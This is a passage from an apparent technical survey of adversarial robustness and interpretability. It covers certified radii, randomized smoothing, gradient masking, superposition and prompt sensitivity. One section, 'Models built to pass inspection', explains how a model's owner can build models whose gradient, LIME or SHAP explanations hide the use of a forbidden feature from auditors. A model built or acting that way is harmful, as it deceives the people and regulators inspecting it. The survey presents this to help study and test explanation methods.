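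Another approach is to estimate the slope only near the input in question, since a network may be steep in places that don't matter for that image. CLEVER, which a team at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab introduced in 2018, is a well-known method of this kind. It samples many points in a small ball around the image and computes the gradient of the margin at each. It keeps the largest gradient from each batch of samples and fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as floods. The upper end of that distribution is its estimate of the steepest slope in the ball. If the margin is 1 and the estimate is 4, the CLEVER score is 1/4 = 0.25. (There is no √2, because the slope is that of the margin itself.)

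The score is an estimate, not a guarantee, because sampling can miss a narrow steep region. It can fail badly if the margin changes in steps, because the gradient is then zero at almost every sampled point. The score then indicates enormous robustness even if the input is very close to the edge of a step.

### Networks built to have a small constant

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying the norms no longer inflates the bound. Designers usually aim for orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix.

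Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose orthogonality. Some add a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I to the training loss, which usually makes W nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. Others train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it, for example with W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. For two activations, this W is a rotation, and training sets its angle. A third group corrects each training step so that W stays orthogonal.

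A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, so training also has to widen them. One suitable loss is

max(0, √2·L·ε − margin)

where the margin is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. It is zero once the network answers correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

Limiting a network's sensitivity makes it somewhat less flexible. ReLU discards part of the signal, and networks that can't amplify signals have trouble making up for the loss. Many designs therefore sort activations or take absolute values instead. Attention, the main component of language models, is harder to constrain because it multiplies the input by itself, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² grows with x. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with certified radii comparable to those of other image classifiers.

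These networks were also small for years. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most had at most 32 million parameters, while their own design reaches two billion. It updates orthogonal matrices directly and moves information around the image by shifting activations one position sideways or up and down. They prove that a shift, with or without a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves every distance. On ImageNet, the design raised the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%.

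A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail in real software. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found errors an attacker could exploit in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than a valid guarantee would allow. Separately, a common method for computing a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and therefore a radius that is too large.

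### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can build a certifiable classifier from any classifier f, including one with attention, without knowing f's weights. It runs f on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to f.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer, and p_B that of the second most common. The certified ℓ2 radius is

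R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

This is another Lipschitz bound. Moving the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change abruptly even if f does. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of an answer's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. A change of length ‖δ‖ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. In the worst case, the two values meet when ‖δ‖ = R. In the example, a change of length 0.64 could at worst bring both probabilities to 0.5.

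Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates a conservative lower bound from a sample of votes, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. A confidence of 99.9% means that sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a certificate that overstates the safe radius, not that 99.9% of attacks will fail. If the lower bound is correct, no change within the certified radius can alter the smoothed classifier's most probable answer. In use, the program also estimates that answer by sampling, which adds a small chance of error.

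Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% risk unacceptable for security. That seems too strict for many uses, since other parts of a system probably fail more often than that. Their objection to the amount of computation is more serious, because certifying one image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the model. Most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250.

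The sample size also limits the radius. If σ = 0.5 and all 1,000 votes agree, p_A is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.2. With 100,000 unanimous votes it is about 1.9, so a hundred times as much computation makes the radius only about 1.5 times as large. More noise would also increase the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Recent methods therefore remove much of the noise with an image-generating model before classifying each copy. With this approach, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25.

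### Good scores for bad reasons

A network can withstand an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby, because its gradients don't help the attack find them. This is called gradient masking, and rescaling the scores can cause it. For example, a two-class model with a margin of 0.5 gives its chosen answer a probability of 62%. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the margin to 50, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the probability to 1. The computed gradient of the loss is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged and the model appears perfectly robust. But rescaling doesn't change the model's decisions, so the nearest adversarial example is as close as before. An attacker who used the gradient of the margin instead would find it.

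Defensive distillation, a defence from the 2010s, is a well-known case of misleading results. Khan and colleagues recount that it seemed to cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, until a better attack succeeded every time. They also cite a re-test of 49 defences with AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks, which found lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

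Some faults in a robustness test are easy to detect. If attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than those that do, the gradients are probably misleading. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so the attack is faulty if a classifier still seems to do better than guessing. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also invites attacks designed for particular defences, because developers may tune their defences to the standard test.

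Certificates avoid gradient masking because they don't depend on an attack, but they don't prevent excessive invariance, where a model's output stays the same when it should change. For example, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has L = 0 and an unlimited certified radius. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, would be 10% with or without an attack. A stability score alone would rank this classifier first, so results need to include accuracy.

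Even accuracy under attack doesn't catch milder cases, because it is measured as if the right answer were the same throughout the allowed range. Suppose a faint patch of infection brightens each pixel in a 5 × 5 block of a healthy X-ray by 0.1. The ℓ2 length of that change is √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5. If a pneumonia network classifies the original X-ray as healthy with a certified radius of 1, it is guaranteed to classify the infected one as healthy too. Choosing a radius is therefore partly a medical judgement about which differences matter.

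### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes a very large model. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives their result as follows. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d inputs, more closely than the noise justifies, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

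The law holds roughly because, in high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all typical inputs. Any one function with Lipschitz constant L is therefore very unlikely to match n random errors in the labels, with a probability of about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to match the errors only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law, that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

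A model needs only about n parameters to fit n training examples, but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 values in each, nd is about 154 million. With one million parameters, the lower limit on L, the model's sensitivity to input changes, is about 12 times as high as it is with 154 million. The real requirement may be lower, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The limit applies only to models that fit the noise in the training data, and it is only a minimum, so a huge model can still be extremely sensitive.

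The original proof of the law requires inputs that cluster around typical values as tightly as Gaussian inputs do. Peter (2026) shows that a weaker, exponential form of clustering is enough, though in some cases the bound is slightly weaker. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes a limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. That limit matters in deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which also need on the order of nd parameters to fit their training data with stable, confident answers.

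More and colleagues try to connect the law to accuracy under attack on new data, a problem Bubeck and Sellke left open. More and colleagues' result allows any distribution of inputs, but the minimum it gives for L is only of the order of n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, and it would hardly rise with a million times as many images. The result therefore places almost no practical limit on an image classifier.

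### The best results so far

The certified results below are from Hu and colleagues, and the tested results are the highest AutoAttack scores that Bunzel lists for each setting. The last column includes only images that the network also classifies correctly.

| Images | Norm and radius | Evidence | Correct, unaltered | Correct, certified or under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 81.7% |
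| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certified | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Tested | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Tested | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Tested | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Tested | 78.80% | 62.12% |

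The certified results are from 2026, but the four tested networks all date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. All four use MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's activations after training. This could also hide gradients, so the 74% that Brau and colleagues give as the best result on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 may be the safer figure.

On CIFAR-10, attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 leave 87.28% of answers correct, while the best certificate covers 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Some of the gap may be images that a better attack would cause the network to misclassify, and some comes from weak proofs or the lower accuracy of Lipschitz networks. The two figures come from different networks, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributes.

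The certified radii are also small by the standards of the usual ℓ∞ tests. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers can convert ℓ2 guarantees into ℓ∞ ones, but the guarantees become much weaker in high dimensions. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43. The 108/255 (0.42) certificate therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to just under 2/255, about a quarter of the limit in the standard test.

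## How robustness and interpretability affect each other

Training a network to withstand attacks also changes its explanations. In the linear example, the standard model has weights of the same size on all 10,000 inputs, so its saliency map is equally bright everywhere. The robust model has a weight on only one input, so its map is one bright point. Both maps are accurate, but the robust model's map is easier to read because the model is simpler. An engineer can't use it to explain the standard model's answers, which depend on all 10,000 inputs.

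### Why robust models have clearer maps

Similarly, in deep networks, the saliency map of a standard image classifier often looks like noise, while the map of a robust one tends to show the outline of the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) offer a geometric explanation in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*.

Take a linear classifier with no bias, which answers "yes" when w·x is positive and "no" when it is negative. Its gradient is w. The shortest way to change the answer is to move the image x along or against w until w·x reaches zero, and each unit of distance changes w·x by ‖w‖. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore

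|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. For an image of a given length, the distance is greatest when the gradient points along the image or directly against it, in other words when the saliency map looks like the picture. If x = (3, 4), a classifier with w = (3, 4) has a distance of 25/5 = 5, the largest possible. One with w = (4, −2) has a distance of only 4/4.47, or about 0.89.

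The result also holds for ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its scores, so the margin s(x) equals x·∇s(x). The usual first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, s(x)/‖∇s(x)‖, therefore equals the alignment between the image and the gradient of the margin. Most real networks have biases, which add a term unrelated to alignment. Saliency maps also usually show the gradient of the top score rather than the margin, which weakens the connection further.

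To test how far this connection holds, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong gradient penalties. On ImageNet, the median alignment between maps and images rose steadily with the median distance to the decision boundary. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on the digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. So maps that resemble their images are a sign that the network is robust, though a single such map doesn't indicate that the network's answer for that image is hard to change.

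Alignment isn't the same as interpretability. The black background pixels of a handwritten digit have a value of zero, so they add nothing to w·x, even though a missing stroke there may distinguish a 3 from an 8.

People also seem to find the mistakes of less sensitive networks more reasonable. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) made small digit-reading networks less sensitive by penalising their gradients, then altered images until each network gave a chosen wrong answer. Eleven people said which digit each altered image most resembled. On handwritten digits, they picked the network's wrong answer for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for a standard one. On photos of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. With so few participants, the result is only suggestive,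 but it fits the idea that fooling a less sensitive network takes a change that people can see.

### Why the maps are sparse

The saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are also sparse, with most pixels close to zero, which alignment doesn't explain. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trace this sparsity to the threat model in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Under an ℓ∞ limit, adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values (its ℓ1 norm). The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42, so the penalty favours the gradient concentrated on one pixel.

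Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks that choose between two classes. In the limit of many examples, many neurons and a very small ε, training produces a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among equally accurate classifiers, it favours those with a low average ℓ1 norm and low complexity. The training objective in the proof matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions, and the proof doesn't cover deep networks. In their experiments, adversarial training did reduce the average ℓ1 norm.

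If this account is right, a sparse map results largely from which changes the engineer chose to guard against, so its sparsity is not evidence that the remaining pixels are the ones a person would pick. An ℓ2 limit instead penalises the gradient's Euclidean length, which does not favour a few bright pixels in this way.

### Borrowing features from a robust network

The clearer features of a robust network can help an engineer debug a different one. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a tool called Barlow that passes images through an adversarially trained network and records the activations just before the class scores. Barlow then selects the 20 activations that carry the most information about the inspected network's errors and fits a small decision tree to predict those errors. To show what an activation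 responds to, Barlow displays the images that produce its highest values, with heat maps, and alters those images to raise the values further.

On a standard ImageNet classifier, Barlow linked a 24.84% increase in the error rate for monasteries to a lack of greenery. For Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, it linked a 10.91% increase to a missing collar. These are only associations, since pictures without greenery may be harder to classify for some other reason. Barlow may also miss failures that depend on faint, non-robust patterns, because the robust network that supplies its features ignores many of them.

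### Attacks on overlapping features

Robust networks may have clearer features partly because they store fewer of them. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network that needs many more features than that can fit them in by superposition, which means giving them overlapping directions. This usually works because only a few features are active on any one input. Nelson Elhage and others suggested in 2022 that attackers can exploit the overlaps.

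Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ its strength. Reading feature j from the activations h gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. A network can learn a threshold that filters out small amounts of it.

Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, which makes the typical overlap about 0.2. The target feature is absent, and the network ignores any reading below 0.5. On an ordinary input, two other features might be active at strength 1. They interfere by at most 0.4, so the target stays off. Now an attacker changes all 99 other features by just 0.05, up or down according to the sign of each overlap. The total is

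99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99

and the target switches on. If the signs were random, the typical total would be √99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as for an attack on thousands of pixels, but it also predicts which features an attack will disturb.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was active, since a network can pack rarely used features more tightly. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped at the point where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

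They also tested the reverse effect by training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, which reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks compared in detail, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Many of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

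This is good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability in toy networks. The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different degrees of adversarial training, and measure superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs with the same number of active features reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

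They write that they have no other explanation for the better reconstructions, but there is at least one. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many weak clues that an attacker could reverse. Its activations then have less to represent, which would make them easier to reconstruct. Superposition might well fall too, but as a side effect, and the vulnerability would come from the weak clues in the data rather than from superposition.

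PGD attacks raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many overlapping features. The one-step fast gradient sign attack raised it only to 128. But heavily altered images might also activate more features simply because they are unlike the training data. Comparing the attacks with equally large random changes would help test this.

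### Shared overlaps and transfer

Superposition could also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to add up evidence for several classes and pick the class with the most. The evidence had to pass through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If wᵢ is the direction of class i, the most efficient attack that turns class j into class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

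wᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ)

An attack can therefore involve a class unrelated to either answer, just because that class's direction overlaps with theirs. The formula depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so two networks that arrange their classes the same way have the same best attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotation of the other.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the arrangement by changing which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. When the evidence was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the classes came in pairs, 33% transferred. A pattern that linked all the classes in a ring forced almost identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

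The team also reports that PGD attacks closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a weak test because the formula in a linear network is the gradient of the margin, which PGD roughly follows by design. The transfer experiment is more informative because the team changed the data and observed the effect on separately trained networks.

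The team tested whether overlaps between class directions in image classifiers predicted how an attack shifts the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the difference is probably arithmetic, because any push in two dimensions moves many scores at once. The two-dimensional classifier was also less accurate, with 58.7% of its answers correct, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

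Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is enough to cause them. The linear model with 10,000 inputs supports this weaker claim, because it has only one direction to represent, and so no superposition, yet tiny input changes still flip its prediction. Standard CIFAR-10 networks are harder to judge. Their last layer often has hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, so the class directions do not have to overlap, but attacks still succeed almost every time. Overlaps in earlier layers could be responsible, but the features there have no known labels.

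If superposition turns out to be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, research on robustness and interpretability will have much the same aim. Superposition would also help explain why robust networks lose accuracy, because a network that stores fewer features has less to base its answers on.

### The same answer with a different map

An explanation is itself an output, and it can be unstable even when the answer is not. If ∇f(x) is the saliency map, a small change δ to the image gives

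∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the Hessian, taken here with respect to the pixels. A sharply curved function has a large H. Take f(x, y) = 50x² + y, starting from x = 0 and y = 0. The gradient is (0, 1), so y gets all the credit. Moving x to 0.02 raises the output by only 0.02, but it changes the gradient to (2, 1), and x now gets twice as much credit as y.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) was an early demonstration that slight changes to an image can disrupt its map. An attacker can even choose the new map, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed. They searched for an altered image x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

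‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation map, h* is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ is the weight on keeping that output the same. In one case, the attack gave a picture of a dog the map of a picture of a cat. In another, it made the map spell out the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on all six explanation methods tested, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The predicted class never changed, and the changes to the images were hard to see.

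Much of the curvature comes from ReLU, whose slope jumps suddenly at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus when they compute the map, and leave the network's predictions alone:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

They prove that a gradient map can move by a distance at most proportional to β. In their tests, lowering β to around 1 recovered the original map from a manipulated image. Averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could still manipulate the smoothed maps, but with much less success.

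Smoothing makes a gradient map more stable without changing the network. A manipulated gradient map correctly records the network's slopes at the altered image, while the smoothed map describes a slightly different network. Ross and Doshi-Velez warned earlier that smoothing can hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. An engineer who wants to know what an attacker could exploit might learn more from the noisy, unsmoothed map.

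### Models built to pass inspection

Someone who controls the model doesn't need to alter any images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's owner can change its gradient maps almost at will while keeping its answers on real data. Real data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and answers inside that part put no limit on the slopes that lead out of it. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data. The model

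f(x) = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁)

then gives the same answers for every value of c, but its gradient is (1 − c, c). If the law forbade a lender to use x₁, setting c = 1 would move all the credit to x₂ without changing a single decision.

Adversarial training would limit this trick but not prevent it. At c = 100 the gradient is (−99, 100), so a tiny change that made the two inputs differ would greatly change the output, and adversarial training would discourage such a model. But for any c between 0 and 1, the absolute slopes still add up to 1, so the model is no more exposed to an ℓ∞ attack than before, and the owner can still choose how to divide the credit between the two inputs.

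LIME and the related method SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others, don't need gradients, but a model's owner can manipulate their explanations too. *Explainability-Guided Defense*, by Wang and colleagues, cites a 2020 demonstration by Slack and others. Both methods run the model on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. A model that can recognise these copies could ignore a forbidden feature when processing them but use it for real cases.

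### Whether adversarial training steadies the map

Limiting a network's slope doesn't limit how quickly that slope changes. The function 0.01 sin(100x) never has a slope steeper than 1, and its output always stays within 0.01 of zero. But its slope swings from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03. A network with a small Lipschitz constant could therefore still have very unstable maps.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added step that blurs the activations of an early layer. The figures below are for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10.

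| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | With blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Correct under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares changes in the map with changes in the network's scores. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the scores hardly change. On pictures of clothing, adversarial training raised this measure from 11.03 to 13.12, and blurring brought it back down to 11.77. Blurring made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

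The worse ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the maps became less stable. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 20% and its scores by 10%, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 10% and 4%, the ratio rises to 2.5 even though both are more stable. Adversarial training is supposed to keep the scores stable, so some increase in the ratio is expected. That would reconcile the two findings, though random noise is a milder test of the maps than deliberate manipulation by an attacker.

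A more direct approach is to attack the maps during training and penalise the network when they change. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), this made the maps of a handwritten-digit classifier much more stable, with little effect on its accuracy.

### Clear maps and faithful maps

Clearer maps can make people trust a network's classifications more, even when the network is less accurate overall. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether each map made them trust the network's classification. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.02 for standard networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. The networks with higher trust ratings were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, both for CIFAR-10 and for clothing. However, the students were rating individual classifications,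 not overall accuracy.

Faithfulness improved much less than trust. On a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels, adversarial training raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 on clothing images. These differences are hard to interpret, because two networks may react differently to missing pixels for reasons unrelated to their maps.

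A clear and faithful map can also show that a network relies on the wrong feature. The metal token in the chest X-rays is a solid, high-contrast object, so a small change to each pixel would not erase it. An adversarially trained pneumonia network might therefore keep relying on the token while learning to ignore faint but genuine signs of disease. Its map would then show the token more sharply, which would help an engineer who knew the token was suspicious, but the network would be worse at detecting pneumonia.

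### Using explanations as a defence

If robust training improves explanations, correcting the explanations might make a network robust. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a method that uses each training image's saliency map to imitate adversarial training. The method improved robustness on four image datasets, and more detailed maps gave larger gains.

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang and colleagues use LIME to decide which parts of an image the network should ignore. They flag a part if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if its gradient is large, or if its LIME score varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image. The next round of training hides the flagged parts, penalises their gradients and adds images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The team reports substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10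 and CIFAR-100, but because the method includes adversarial training, the gains alone don't show how much the explanations contributed.

The team's theoretical argument also has a gap. It assumes that the flagged inputs have small gradients, then leaves them out of the calculation as if the gradients were zero. But attacks work by adding up small effects. If 2,000 flagged inputs each have a gradient of 0.01, an attacker who may change each by 8/255 can lower the margin by

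2,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.63

which is enough to overturn a prediction with a margin of 0.5.

Earlier results from Ross and Doshi-Velez also suggest caution. Their gradient-penalised networks resisted attacks designed for other networks but seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them, even with a single gradient step. On images of house numbers, adding adversarial training gave the best protection against both kinds of attack. A convincing test of an explanation-guided defence would use an attacker who knows how the defence selects the inputs to suppress and can optimise against the whole procedure. Success in the developers' own tests is weak evidence, because many earlier defences did worse when others re-tested them.

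A better-founded approach is to use a model whose explanation is also its decision rule. A prototype classifier stores typical examples of each class and gives an input the class of the nearest one. Let d₁ be the distance to that example and d₂ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. A change δ can alter each distance by at most ‖δ‖, so the answer is safe as long as

‖δ‖ < (d₂ − d₁)/2

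The same two distances explain the answer and guarantee it against every attack within that limit.

Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so prototype classifiers for images usually compare the activations of a deep network. Khan and colleagues prove that if an answer is safe within a distance ε in activation space, and the network magnifies input changes by at most L near that image, the whole system is safe for input changes up to ε/L. For example, if ε = 0.6 and L = 3, the safe input distance is 0.2. Their noise-based training doesn't guarantee such a bound L. Comparing activations also makes the explanation harder to interpret. A doctor can learn from an old X-ray that the model treats as similar only if the similarity is in the lungs rather than in image features specific to the hospital that took it.

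## Sensitivity to wording in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only replace a token or leave it alone, so a limit such as 8/255 per pixel has no direct counterpart in text. A threat model for text must instead specify which kinds of edits are allowed, such as typos, layout changes or paraphrases.

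### What counts as a small change

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies edits by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. The number of altered words does not reliably indicate whether the answer should change. Adding "not" to a question may reverse the right answer, while a faithful paraphrase can replace most of the words without changing it. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked that the meaning was the same. Turning one paraphrase into another took, on average, about 72 word edits for every 100 words of text.

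Layout is easier to define precisely. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) provides a grammar for it. The grammar lists the permitted punctuation after field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the spacing between fields, and the capitalisation and numbering styles. Layouts that differ only in these choices count as equivalent, which gives a definite set of edits that clearly leave the task unchanged.

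Gradients are still useful because the model turns each token into a vector before processing it. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to explain why wording matters. If an edit replaces a token's vector e with e′, the margin changes by roughly g·(e′ − e), where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to e. The distances between token vectors are fixed and can be large, so this estimate is less reliable than it is for a pixel that changes by 1/255.

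### Measuring stability on sampled answers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. One answer per wording can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of a correct answer to question i in wording j, which a tester can estimate from repeated samples. Average accuracy is the mean of all the pᵢⱼ. The worst case among k wordings is

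the average, over questions i, of min pᵢⱼ, where j ranges over the k wordings

Agreement is the chance that two different wordings of the same question get the same verdict, right or wrong.

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in ten wordings each, and every pᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1. The model gets 20 questions right in all ten wordings and each of the other 80 wrong in exactly one. That is 920 right answers out of 1,000, so average accuracy is 92%, but worst-case accuracy is 20%. For a question with one failure, 36 of the 45 pairs of wordings agree, so overall agreement is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%.

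If the failures are spread evenly, every wording gets eight questions wrong and scores 92%. Someone who compared only the ten wordings' overall scores would see no difference and might conclude that wording didn't matter. Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that the combination of a particular wording with a particular question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, averaged over four models. Few wordings were best or worst for every question, so choosing one good prompt template would leave much of the problem unsolved.

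Worst-case scores also need a control for chance. A model unaffected by wording, with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt, will get all ten wordings right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Running the original wording ten times would show how much of the apparent instability comes from sampling.

### Early results and a dispute about scoring

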